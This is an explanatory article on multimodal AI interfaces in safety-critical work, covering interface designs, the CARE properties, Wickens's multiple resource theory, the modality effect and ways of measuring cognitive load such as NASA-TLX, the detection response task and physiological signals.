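# Multimodal AI interfaces in safety-critical use: cognitive load, usability and verification

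## What a multimodal AI interface is

A multimodal AI interface lets a person and a machine exchange information through two or more channels, called *modalities*, and uses machine learning to interpret at least some of the input. Input modalities include speech, gesture, gaze and touch, and output modalities include images, sounds, synthetic speech and vibration. The modalities can be all input, all output or a mix. Examples include a car that takes spoken commands and responds on its screen, and a robot that responds to a spoken word and a pointed finger.

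The idea goes back to *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980), which describes a system in a room at MIT. A user wearing a position sensor on the wrist pointed at a wall-sized screen and said where a shape should go. The computer read where the user was pointing when the user said "there". In their summary of *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, so the system could ask the user about ambiguous input.

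*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task and its interface place on a person's limited working memory and attention. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually call it mental workload. ISO's international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines *usability* as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. The standard treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, so the same voice interface may work well in a quiet office and have poor usability in a lorry cab.

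Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people, cause significant property damage or harm the environment. Its examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. Much of the research on multimodal interfaces in safety-critical settings comes from places where people's eyes or hands are already busy: cars, cockpits, operating theatres, factories and the stations where operators supervise drones.

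Engineers have to verify and validate such a system to show that it is fit for its job. Verification, as NASA defines it, proves that a product complies with its written requirements, the "shall" statements. Validation shows that the product serves its purpose in the setting where people will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a bench test can verify that an interface meets the requirement that it shall highlight a valve before closing it, but engineers need validation to find out whether an operator in gloves and ear defenders notices the highlight in time.

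### One request, from sensor to feedback

When a technician in a chemical plant points at a pipe rack and says "close that valve", a multimodal interface puts several steps of software between the technician and the valve. In a lecture on safety-critical systems, Thomas (2017) traces many of the field's methods to such plants, which people once ran by hand using valves, switches and pumps.

A multimodal AI interface starts with sensors. A microphone records the user's voice and a camera or hand tracker records the position of the hand, but these sensors output only numbers. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) describes a desktop system with which users build moving parts for a 3D castle by talking and gesturing. Its microphone takes 16,000 samples a second, and its hand-tracking software sends ten pointing updates a second.

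Recognition software turns the sensor readings into possible words and objects. A speech recogniser produces the text "close that valve", while a gesture recogniser extends a line from the finger and lists the objects near it. People point imprecisely, and *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for instructing robots by voice, gaze and pointing, was most accurate when it considered everything within 11 degrees of the finger's direction and 14 degrees of the gaze. At three metres, 11 degrees covers about 60 centimetres on every side of the line, which on a pipe rack could include several valves.

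Fusion combines the candidates into one command. The words supply the action and the kind of object, and the finger narrows down which object. *Beyond Language* (2026), a benchmark for this task, is based on the premise that neither source is sufficient alone. Fusion programs commonly pair a word with a gesture only if both fall within a set time span, called the temporal window.

The interface then needs a check to determine whether the machine acts. In the castle system, a language model assigns each command a confidence value, and if the value is below a threshold, the system asks the user a question instead of making the edit. IntenBot displays up to nine possible instructions, ranked by likelihood, and the robot stays still until the user confirms one. A real valve would probably need more than either check, such as an interlock that prevents it from closing while a certain pump is running,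 however high the confidence.

The last step is feedback, which the interface gives through its output modalities. El Alaoui and colleagues' system highlights the target, carries out the command and then speaks its status. In the plant, a highlight on the wrong valve would give the technician a chance to stop. A status signal from the valve itself would show whether it had closed, rather than only that the software had sent the command.

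In the castle system, the median time from calling the language model to handling its response was 4.0 seconds, and it exceeded 8.2 seconds in one turn in ten. Those figures exclude the wait for the end of speech and for transcription. IntenBot needed about 15 seconds to produce its list. Such delays are tolerable when a system is fetching a drink, but whether they are tolerable when it is operating a valve depends on what the pipe carries.

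### Three designs

The oldest design has a separate recogniser for each modality and a fusion program that combines their results using handwritten rules. Engineers can read the rules and test them one at a time, but users must keep to the combinations the programmers foresaw. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that learning such protocols adds to cognitive load. Their own system and the castle system are hybrids that keep the separate recognisers but use a language model instead of fusion rules to combine the results.

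In a *cascade*, components run in sequence. For a voice assistant, these are typically a speech recogniser, a language model that works on the transcript, and a speech synthesiser. The language model never receives what the transcript omits, such as an anxious tone, and an early mistake carries through to later components. In a noisy-audio example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model then predicted the wrong object and action.

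The third design is a single *omni-modal model*, one neural network that processes text, images and audio together. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an early example, replaced a cascade. *OmniVChat* (2026) gives GPT-4o's average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds. Such models avoid the separate transcript but still make errors. In the same noisy-audio comparison, a model that took speech directly identified the type of request correctly but replaced the word "rap" with "rock", which would be like choosing the right action but the wrong valve in a plant.

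Two multimodal products in use in 2026 are Google's Live API and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. The Live API, a service on which other companies build assistants, accepts continuous streams of audio, images and text. Qwen3.5-Omni takes in sound and video and can also issue function calls, structured commands that make other software act, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared seven omni-modal models from four providers on turning speech into such calls. Some recent systems are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time, and *Omni-Life* (2026) describes a newer group that adds continuous vision. Both Google's service and Alibaba's model are general-purpose, so a company that put one in a vehicle or a control room would still have to validate it there.

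It is not settled whether models that take audio directly cope better with noise than cascades, which transcribe the speech first. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the two designs, using the same underlying language model for both in three cases. In one of these pairs, when both systems misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time, so taking audio directly had made little difference. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 percentage points ahead of the strongest cascade at judging sentiment to 5.6 points behind. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the reverse with a newer model that took audio directly. In clean sound, that model gave exactly the right answer to 76.1% of spoken questions, against 72.3% for a closely matched cascade, and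 it kept its lead in noise. The studies differ in language, task and models, and the models in both have since had successors, so a buyer would do better to test the candidate systems in the noise where they will be used than to choose a design on principle.

The designs no longer differ much in speed either. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 755 milliseconds to the first sound of a reply from a cascade and about 702 from an omni-modal model running in the cloud. The cascade has a clearer advantage for safety work because it leaves a transcript, which lets an investigator see whether the recogniser or the language model went wrong. Billa did find the words of the transcript inside two of the speech models, but only by probing their internal states, which a maintenance engineer cannot do from a log.

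### The CARE properties

Whatever the design, somebody has to settle how the modalities divide up the work. In 1995 Joëlle Coutaz and colleagues proposed four properties for describing this, known by their initials as CARE. Bouchet, Madani and colleagues, in *Formal Testing of Multimodal Interactive Systems*, illustrate them with everyday computer tasks:

- *Complementarity*: each modality carries a different part of the message. The user says "delete this file" while clicking on an icon.
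- *Assignment*: only one modality will do. The user must click a particular button to close a window.
- *Redundancy*: several modalities carry the same information. To reformat a disk, the user must give the command both by voice and with the mouse.
- *Equivalence*: the user may choose. Either a click or the spoken words "empty trash" will empty the trash.

The four properties apply to individual tasks rather than whole systems, so one plant could use all of them. Saying "Close that valve" while pointing at it is complementary. The designers could make the command redundant by requiring the technician to say the valve's full number as well as point at it. They could also offer a touch panel as an equivalent way to give the command, and assign the emergency stop to a physical button.

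These choices determine what happens when a sensor fails. If the microphone breaks, the user can still complete the task with an equivalent touch panel, but a complementary command loses its spoken half. The term "redundancy" is confusing because engineers often use it for a spare part that takes over from a broken one. In the disk example, the user must supply both inputs, so redundancy protects against a misheard command but not a broken microphone.

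### What an added channel brings and costs

In a multimodal interface, a spoken warning can reach a driver whose eyes are on the road, and pointing can clarify what a speaker means by "that". *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives factory noise, which can make spoken commands hard to interpret, as one reason to use gestures in factories. *Towards deployment-centric multimodal AI beyond vision and language* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system with good monitoring can detect when one data source fails and compensate using the others. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits Sharon Oviatt with showing that users of multimodal interfaces spread cognitive load across complementary channels and make fewer errors than they do with one channel.

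Recent experiments support part of this. El Alaoui and colleagues asked twelve people to reproduce moving targets, such as an opening door, with a nominal limit of three minutes each. Participants declared themselves finished in 47% of trials with speech alone, 69% when they could also point, and 89% when they could also show sizes and movements with their hands. Only the difference between 47% and 89% was statistically reliable, and the accuracy of the results did not differ reliably. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the physical demand at 2.9 with speech alone and 23.3 with every channel. The tasks were short and done at a desk, and no participant was wearing gloves or working a twelve-hour shift.

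The IntenBot experiments, also with twelve people each, suggest that it matters whether users choose the channels themselves. Participants who could combine voice, gaze and pointing as they liked reported lower mental demand than with voice alone, at similar speed and accuracy. In another condition, the researchers trained the same participants to say as little as possible while pointing. They used fewer words but succeeded less often at the first attempt than when they chose freely, and several found that the short commands took effort to compose. In an earlier experiment in the series, participants found gaze and pointing hard to use when they also had to watch a demanding visual test. This result is more directly relevant to safety because drivers and pilots face roughly similar visual demands for much of their working day.

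User ratings do not capture the problems that multiple modalities create for the machine. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that another modality may add only noise or repetition. Two modalities can also contradict each other, as when the technician says "valve four" and points at valve five. Bouchet and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which the software combines an unrelated word and gesture into a command that nobody gave, because the two occurred close together in time. Testers have to look for such cases across all the possible orders and timings of inputs, which grow in number with each added modality.

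## How people share attention between sight, hearing and touch

A driver can listen to a spoken instruction while watching the road, but still has to understand, remember and act on it. Whether a second channel helps depends on which resources the two tasks compete for. Multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the 1970s onwards, is an influential attempt to predict this. Some of the software engineers use to estimate crew workload builds on it.

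### Multiple resource theory

In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens recounts comparing more than 50 studies in which people did two tasks at once. How well people coped depended partly on whether the tasks used the same mental structures. When the structures differed, people could sometimes take on a harder version of one task without getting worse at the other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had described attention in 1973 as a single pool of mental effort. A single pool alone would not explain these results, because interference would then depend only on how hard the tasks were, and it would make no difference whether a driver saw or heard a message.

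Wickens concluded that people have several limited supplies of processing capacity, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. His model separates these resources along four dimensions:

- *Stage*: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response.
- *Code*: spatial activity, such as judging a gap in traffic, uses different resources from verbal activity.
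- *Sense*: hearing uses different resources from sight. This division applies only to perception.
- *Visual channel*: focal vision reads text and recognises objects, while ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up movement and orientation.

A driver can glance at a sign with focal vision while holding the lane with ambient vision, because the two use separate resources. Multitasking still takes effort when tasks use separate resources. Seeing and hearing both draw on perception, and someone who reads one message while listening to another has to process the language in both.

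Wickens wanted each dimension of his model to match both a division in the anatomy of the brain and a choice that designers face, such as keyboard or voice. This version of the model does not include touch, which he listed in 2008 among the additions still to be made, so it gives no score for a vibrating seat or wristband.

### Scoring a driving task

The computational version of multiple resource theory calculates total interference as task demand plus resource conflict. Horrey and Wickens applied it to driving in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*. They rated each task's demand on eight resources, from 0 upwards, and added up the ratings. They then gave every pair of resources a conflict value between 0 and 1. Most values lie between 0.2, the assumed baseline for doing two things at once, and 0.8. Two spoken responses get the maximum of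 1.0 because nobody can say two things at the same time.

One example is a driver in city traffic who has to read back a phone number. The number either appears on a screen near the middle of the dashboard or comes through the car's speakers. City driving has a demand score of 6, made up of two points for focal vision, one for ambient vision, two for spatial thinking and one for steering and other manual responses. The screen task has a score of 4 and the spoken task has a score of 6.

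The table gives the published conflict values between each part of the side task and each part of driving. Horrey and Wickens print only half of their matrix, so we treat it as symmetrical in the sums.

| Part of the side task | Focal vision | Ambient vision | Spatial thinking | Manual response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the number | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Hearing the number | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
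| Keeping it in mind | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Saying it aloud | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With the screen, the conflict is 2.5 + 2.2 + 1.6 = 6.3. With the speakers, it is 1.7 + 2.2 + 1.6 = 5.5. Using the speakers reduces conflict by only 0.8 because the driver has to remember the number and say it aloud in either case.

Demand, however, favors the screen. It totals 10 for driving with the screen and 12 for driving with the speakers, because Horrey and Wickens rated the spoken task as more demanding on memory and response. Adding the raw numbers would also favor the screen, at 16.3 against 17.5. Horrey and Wickens instead rescale each part so that the easiest combination gets 0 and the hardest gets 1. Across the nine combinations of road and display they studied, this gives the screen 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the speakers 1 + 0 = 1.0, so the lower total now favors speech.

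The scores depend heavily on which combinations the designer compares. If the designer had compared only these two, the same rescaling would have given each a score of 1. Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that the model ranks designs relative to one another and that choosing the values takes expertise. Some of the values look odd. For example, keeping words in mind has a higher conflict value with ambient vision (0.7) than with focal vision (0.5), although people use focal vision to read digits.

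They tested the model on 25 drivers in a simulator, using three types of road and presenting the number on the dashboard screen, through the speakers or on a display just below the horizon. The predicted scores accounted for 85% of the variation in how much driving slowed the side task, though Wickens later gave the figure as 92%. The scores accounted for 98% of the variation in responses to road hazards, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because hazards were rare and the researchers fitted the line to only three averaged points.

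For lane keeping, the scores accounted for just 2%. The drivers seem to have prioritized steering and let their side task performance and hazard responses get worse. Ambient vision probably helped them stay in lane while they glanced down. A safety test that measured only lane position would have missed the decline in hazard responses.

*A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) supports the central idea. In the study, 39 people followed a moving target while doing a digit task in virtual reality. A model that included demand and resource conflict fitted the results better than one with demand alone. Adding a penalty for the visual angle between the tasks improved the fit further. The driving matrix has no such penalty, so the dashboard screen and the display near the horizon have the same conflict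 score and differ only in demand.

### Objections to separate resources

That angle penalty bears on an old objection to the idea that the senses draw on separate mental structures. People may find it hard to watch two displays simply because their eyes have to move between them (scanning), and hard to follow two sounds because one drowns out the other (masking). List Apart's *Multimodal Perception When Multitasking Works*, an article for designers, credits Wickens himself with the point that these two effects could explain the advantage of mixing senses. The explanation matters for design because, if scanning is the main problem, moving a display closer to the driver's line of sight could provide much of the benefit of speech.

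Researchers also disagree about how many resources there are. David Boles and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of related measurements, and identified 17, 14 of them perceptual. Wickens responded to their proposal in *How Many Resources and How to Identify Them?* (2007). The disagreement matters because a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers add a new resource each time a prediction fails. Wickens's 2008 article does treat some low correlations as signs of additional resources. He limits such additions by requiring each resource to match brain anatomy and a real design choice, but this requirement does not settle the number.

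Another school holds that people are limited mainly by having to choose responses more or less one at a time. On this view, a driver who is deciding whether to brake will be slow to answer a voice assistant, even after hearing the question clearly. Wickens regards this bottleneck theory as a version of his own, with one very scarce resource at the response stage. The two theories have different implications for design, though, because under the bottleneck theory the timing of a message matters more than which sense it uses.

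Some interference has little to do with resources. People confuse similar material, for instance when they look at one set of digits while remembering another. Sounds can also draw attention away from another task. Wickens calls this auditory preemption and lists it among the ways people divide attention badly. This is a problem for safety-critical interfaces. A spoken message can have a lower conflict score than a screen and still distract a driver from the road at the wrong moment, and the model's total score does not show which task will suffer.

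### Speech, text and pictures

Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, supports a similar conclusion about mixing sight and sound. The theory is based on the small capacity of working memory, and Paas and van Merriënboer (2020) describe its practical aim as replacing unproductive load with productive load. Its best-known finding about modalities is the *modality effect*, in which people learn more from a picture or animation when the explanation is spoken than when it is written.

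People can learn more from a diagram when the words that go with it are spoken rather than written. Mousavi and colleagues found this effect in 1995 with teaching material that was partly heard and partly seen, and two other teams later confirmed it with different material. In *Multimodal Interfaces*, Dumas, Lalanne and Oviatt (2009) trace the usual explanation to Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, in which speech goes into a store for words and sounds while the diagram occupies a separate store for images and spatial layouts. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that people cannot read a caption and study a diagram at the same time.

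According to Stiller, Freitag and colleagues, the older experiments supporting the modality effect mostly used mathematics or physics lessons of no more than five minutes, in laboratories, at a pace the learner did not control. Later experiments also found the effect in self-paced lessons of up to 90 minutes. But Stiller (2007), in *The Modality Principle in Multimedia Learning*, cites studies in which it disappeared or written text did better. One likely reason is that readers who control the pace can slow down, skip ahead and go back.

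Hendrick reports in *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* that a meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's experiments from 1990 to 2022 also found that pace matters. Spoken words were among the more reliable aids when students did not control the pace. The average benefit was 0.37 standard deviations, but this is not an estimate of the modality effect because it covers all the design principles Mayer tested. It also comes from one researcher's body of work.

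Speech has another weakness, which cognitive load theorists call the *transient information effect*. Spoken words are gone once they are said, so the listener has to remember the beginning of a message while taking in the rest. The effect applies when the message is long or complicated and the listener cannot replay it. An operator should have little trouble with "Close valve four", but an eight-step shutdown procedure read aloud could easily overload them, and a list that stays on the screen would work better. The phone numbers in the driving experiment were 4, 7 or 10 digits long, which may partly explain why the researchers rated the spoken version as more demanding.

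The *redundancy effect* predicts that when a system presents the same explanation as text and as speech, people spend extra effort comparing the two versions when they need only one. This happens when each version makes sense by itself, and the extra effort is likely to be greatest when there is also a picture to look at. The theory therefore partly conflicts with deliberate redundancy of the CARE kind. However, for a short alert, or in a room so noisy that the operator may miss the words, the benefit of a second copy can easily outweigh the extra effort.

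Most of this research measures what students remember from a lesson, but control room operators must act quickly and correctly. Cao, Theune and Nijholt (2009), in *Towards cognitive-aware multimodal presentation*, came closer to these conditions by giving people a task meant to be as hard as they could handle. They found that the choice of modality affected performance, workload and stress.

### Two senses and one estimate

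So far, the best that a second sense can do is stay out of the way of the first. When both senses pick up the same fact, they can also make a person's judgement more precise. Suppose a technician both sees and feels how far a valve handle has turned. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error, and v1 and v2 are the variances of those errors. The most precise weighted average gives more weight to the less variable sense, and its variance is:

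combined variance = (v1 × v2)/(v1 + v2)

If sight has a standard deviation of 4 degrees and touch one of 3 degrees, the variances are 16 and 9. Touch gets 64% of the weight and sight gets 36%. The combined variance is 144/25, or 5.76, so the standard deviation is 2.4 degrees, lower than for either sense alone.

This holds only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the best possible standard deviation is about 2.9 degrees. If it is 0.75, the best possible is 3 degrees, which is no better than touch alone. Shared errors are common in machinery. If the handle has slipped on its stem, sight and touch both give the same wrong angle. Similarly, when a light and a buzzer depend on one faulty sensor, having both makes a false alarm easier to notice but gives no further evidence that the alarm is correct.

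Both estimates must also be of the same thing. If the technician is looking at a valve turned to 10 degrees while holding another turned to 90, the weighted average is about 61 degrees, which is wrong for both valves. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees because it does not use the difference between the two estimates.

Face-to-face speech usually meets the condition that both cues concern the same thing, since the lips and voice carry the same words. Dumas and colleagues cite evidence that listeners understand more words when they can also see the speaker. But the formula describes an ideal observer, and a hurried operator may attend to one sense and ignore the other.

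### When users combine channels

Sharon Oviatt studied how people choose to give commands to a machine. In *Integration and Synchronization of Input Modes during Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction*, Oviatt, DeAngeli and Kuhn (1997) asked 18 people to find houses and update maps by speaking, writing with a pen or doing both. A hidden assistant played the part of the computer, so the results reflect what people chose to do with a system that understood nearly everything.

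Nearly all the participants said they preferred to interact multimodally, yet they combined speech and pen in only 19% of their 871 commands. The rate varied widely with the type of command. When people had to specify a place, for example to add a building or measure a distance, they combined the two between 51% and 77% of the time, depending on the command. When they selected an object already on the map, they did so between 14% and 36% of the time. They did so for only about 1% of general commands, such as printing.

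Researchers often quote a different figure for spatial commands, 86%, which Oviatt's *Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (1999) gives as the share that people issued multimodally. In the original paper, however, 86% is the share of multimodal commands that were spatial. The contrast with general commands is large either way, but a designer would be wrong to expect users to combine channels for almost every spatial command.

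In combined commands, the participants also divided the content between the pen and speech. They always showed location with the pen and almost always spoke the action. Someone using speech alone might say "Add a boat dock on the west end of Reward Lake", while someone who also had a pen might draw a line and say "Add dock here". In CARE terms, the participants used the channels as complements and rarely gave the same information in both.

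In an experiment Oviatt's group reported in 2004, users of a flexible interface combined channels in 59.2% of their commands when tasks were easy, 65.5% at moderate difficulty, 68.2% at high difficulty and 75.0% at very high difficulty. The context of the conversation had a bigger effect. Users combined channels in 18.6% of commands that referred to something already under discussion, and in 77.1% of those that introduced something new. The researchers concluded that users were managing the limits of their working memory by spreading information across channels.

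These figures show what people did as load rose, but not whether combining channels reduced that load. Serious errors and response times also increased with difficulty, as they would whether the strategy helped a lot, a little or not at all. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give people the same hard tasks with and without the option to combine channels. *Multimodal Input*, a textbook chapter, describes the benefit as something researchers believe, which is suitably cautious.

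The trend may have another explanation. In related flood-management tasks from the same group, harder tasks were those that mentioned more places and directions. If the 2004 tasks followed the same pattern, people may have used the pen more often because they had more to point out on the map. The 1997 results would predict this even if memory played no part.

Ruiz, in *Cognitive load measurement in multimodal interfaces*, found that people doing a traffic-management task tended to repeat information in speech and gesture under low load, but split it between the two under high load. In a second experiment, with pen and speech, the quality of their input deteriorated more as load rose. A program that combines these inputs may therefore have to interpret the least repetitive and least clear commands when the operator is under the most strain.

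Fewer studies compare multimodal and single-channel interfaces directly. In the small IntenBot experiments, mental demand was lower when people could combine channels freely than when they used voice alone. Another study found lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, with the multimodal version of an interface than with the single-channel version. Those skin conductance results were preliminary, and arousal can fall for reasons other than a lighter load on memory.

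## How cognitive load is measured

Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they infer it from how hard people say a task was, how well they did it, signals from their bodies, or changes in how they speak and move. Other factors also affect all four measures. This is a particular problem when comparing interfaces with different modalities, because the modality itself can change the reading. For example, pointing at a pipe rack may raise the heart rate slightly even if the command took no thought.

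### Self-report

Questionnaires are the most widely used approach because they are easy to give, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). The most influential is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which a group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed over three years and more than 40 experiments. Under the procedure in NASA's manual, a person rates a task on six scales. Each scale is a line with 20 equal steps, and ratings convert to numbers from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means more load on every scale.

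The index weights its scales because people disagree about what makes a task hard. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5.

Suppose a technician has just closed a series of valves by voice and gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
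|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 305 | 15 | 915 |

The weighted score is 915/15 = 61.0. The plain average of the six ratings is 305/6 = 50.8. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which the technician rated low and never picked. Without that scale, the plain average would be 57.0.

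Many researchers skip the weights and report the plain average, known as raw TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that such changes make studies hard to compare. With a multimodal interface, the choice of score can change the result. If adding pointing raised the technician's physical demand from 20 to 50 and changed nothing else, the raw score would rise by 5 points and the weighted score would stay at 61.0. Both scores are defensible, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the data can get either result. It is safer to choose in advance and also publish the six ratings, because the total includes physical and time demands, not just cognitive load.

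The index also usually gives one score for a whole task, so it does not separately show ten bad seconds when the recogniser misheard a valve number. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, point out that people may forget parts of a long task or judge it by how it ended. NASA's manual suggests replaying a video of the task and stopping it for ratings. In two simulations, ratings given this way correlated highly with ratings given during the task. Asking during the task avoids the memory problem but can change the state being measured because, as *Dual Frequency Head Maps* notes, answering questions can rouse somebody doing a monotonous job.

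Some people also misread the labels at the ends of a scale, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Employees evaluating their employer's new interface have a reason to rate it favorably.

### Performance and the detection response task

Time and errors on the main task are closest to what an employer cares about, and software can often log them as they happen. But people usually try harder as a task gets harder, so their results can hold steady while their load rises. Zhou, Yu and colleagues, in *Multimodal Behavioral and Physiological Signals as Indicators of Cognitive Load*, add that performance sometimes cannot be scored at the time. For example, two operators in a control-room emergency may take different actions and both be right.

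A side task measures cognitive load by how much capacity the main task leaves over. The standard one for driving is the detection response task (DRT), defined in ISO 17488 (ISO, 2016). While using the interface, the driver receives a simple signal every 3 to 5 seconds, at random intervals, and presses a button attached to a finger as soon as they notice it. The signal is a light on a stalk attached to the head, a light in the forward view, or a vibration on the body. It stops when the driver responds, or after one second if they don't.

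In the detection response task (DRT), a response counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. Anything faster is too quick to be a real reaction. Researchers compare the average response time and hit rate with a baseline in which the same person does the DRT without the interface. Slower responses and fewer hits indicate higher load.

ISO treats the mental control needed for planning, deciding and remembering as a single limited resource that is not tied to any one sense, so a person's response to a buzz on the collarbone can reveal the load of a conversation. This view is closer to single-pool theories of attention than to Wickens's separate resources, at least for this kind of demand.

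Average response time is misleading without the miss rate because it leaves out missed signals. Suppose a driver using one interface answers eight signals in 500 milliseconds each and two in 1,500, for an average of 700. With a second interface, the driver answers the same eight in 500 milliseconds each but misses the other two. The average drops to 500, so the second interface looks faster even though it is worse, because the driver missed two signals.

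Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested drivers on public roads in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. Drivers missed 29% of vibration signals while following a map, 43% during a hands-free phone call and 52% during a deliberately hard memory task. The miss rate distinguished the phone call from both other tasks, but response time did not reliably distinguish it from either. Response time was the more useful measure in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, because drivers caught about 96% of signals in manual driving, which left the hit rate little room to change.

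The detection response task (DRT) samples cognitive load more often than a questionnaire, but its resolution is still coarse. Signals come 4 seconds apart on average, or about 15 a minute, so a single spoken command may coincide with one signal or none. To test a command as short as "close that valve", an experimenter would have to string together dozens of commands.

Slow responses can also come from too little load. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes studies of partly automated driving in which researchers found the same slowing but explained it in opposite ways. Some said that supervising the car had increased the drivers' workload, others that the drivers had become bored or drowsy. One team also recorded brain activity and found more alpha waves, which usually accompany relaxation, so drowsiness was the better explanation in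 that study. The DRT alone could not have distinguished drowsiness from higher workload. Operators who supervise a mostly automatic plant could also become bored or drowsy, so a slow response from them is not necessarily a sign of overload.

DRT scores also do not translate directly into crash risk. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little thought but keeps the driver's eyes off the road.

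### When the test competes with the interface

Every side task uses some of the person's senses and muscles, and a multimodal interface may need the same ones. A tactile DRT is a poor way to test an interface that vibrates, because the driver has to tell two vibrations apart and one can mask the other. The resulting misses would look like cognitive load even if the driver had little to think about. Stojmenova and Sodnik advise against that combination and suggest the tactile version for visual or auditory interfaces. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, a study of infantry squad leaders, used vibration because its other tasks relied on sight and hearing.

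Spoken side tasks cause similar problems with voice interfaces. In the n-back task, a person hears a series of digits and repeats each one aloud, either immediately or after one or two more digits. A slow response may only mean that the person was giving a command. The speech recogniser may also treat the digits as part of a command, causing errors that would not happen in normal use. Sound signals also have limits. Stojmenova and Sodnik support a DRT with a 4 kHz tone, but ISO's 2016 standard does not include it, and synthetic speech could mask the tone.

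The DRT's button press can also conflict with using the interface. ISO warns that slow DRT responses may reflect competition for the hands when an interface needs one or more manual inputs per second. The same probably applies to interfaces with frequent gestures.

The DRT also disturbs what it measures. In an experiment that Stojmenova and Sodnik describe, drivers varied their acceleration more and took longer over a memory task when they also had to respond to DRT signals. Their pupil size did not change reliably. Experimenters should therefore measure how long a command takes in separate runs without the DRT.

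### Signals from the body

Physiological measures avoid asking the person to do anything extra. The main ones differ greatly in speed:

| Signal | What the equipment records | Typical score | Response | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Diameter, by camera | Percentage change from rest | About a second | Light, emotion |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, by electrodes on a hand or foot | Average level, or size of peaks | A few seconds | Heat, stress, movement |
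| Heart-rate variability (HRV) | Time between heartbeats | Variation over a window | About 30 seconds to several minutes | Exertion, breathing, speech |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp | Strength of theta, alpha and beta waves | Under a second | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, using light | Change from rest | Several seconds | Movement, blood flow in the scalp |

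Pupil size varies so much between people that researchers compare each person with their own baseline. *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload* (2025) uses the percentage change, so a pupil that widens from 4.0 to 4.4 millimetres scores 10%. Higher load tends to widen the pupil, but bright light narrows it, and light often has the larger effect. Zhou and colleagues report an arithmetic experiment in which screen brightness changed pupil size more than task difficulty did, and the effect of difficulty was not statistically reliable.

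Differences in screen brightness could bias a comparison between interfaces based on pupil size. If the speech-only version has a dark screen and the multimodal version shows a bright map, the map will narrow users' pupils and make the multimodal version look easier. The experimenter can match the screens' brightness, or take each baseline while the person looks at the relevant screen without doing a task. Neither method fully solves the problem in a car, where the light outside keeps changing.

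A common HRV score is RMSSD, the root mean square of the differences between successive heartbeat intervals. Intervals of 800, 850, 820 and 860 milliseconds differ by 50, 30 and 40 milliseconds, which gives an RMSSD of about 41 milliseconds. A real recording needs many more beats. According to textbooks, RMSSD should fall under strain.

The heart also responds to the body's position and effort. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites a case in which squatting, not mental workload, raised the heart rate. Users of the castle-building system rated it as more physically demanding with all channels available than with speech alone, so comparing heart rates between those two versions would have mixed the effects of arm movement and mental workload. Comparing a voice version with a touch-panel version causes a similar problem, because talking changes breathing, and breathing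 changes heart rate variability (HRV).

EEG is fast and comes closest to measuring brain activity directly. Signs of load include weaker alpha waves and stronger theta waves at the front of the head. But when a person gives spoken commands, the jaw muscles produce electrical signals that EEG also picks up. fNIRS is less sensitive to these signals but too slow to show which word in a sentence caused difficulty.

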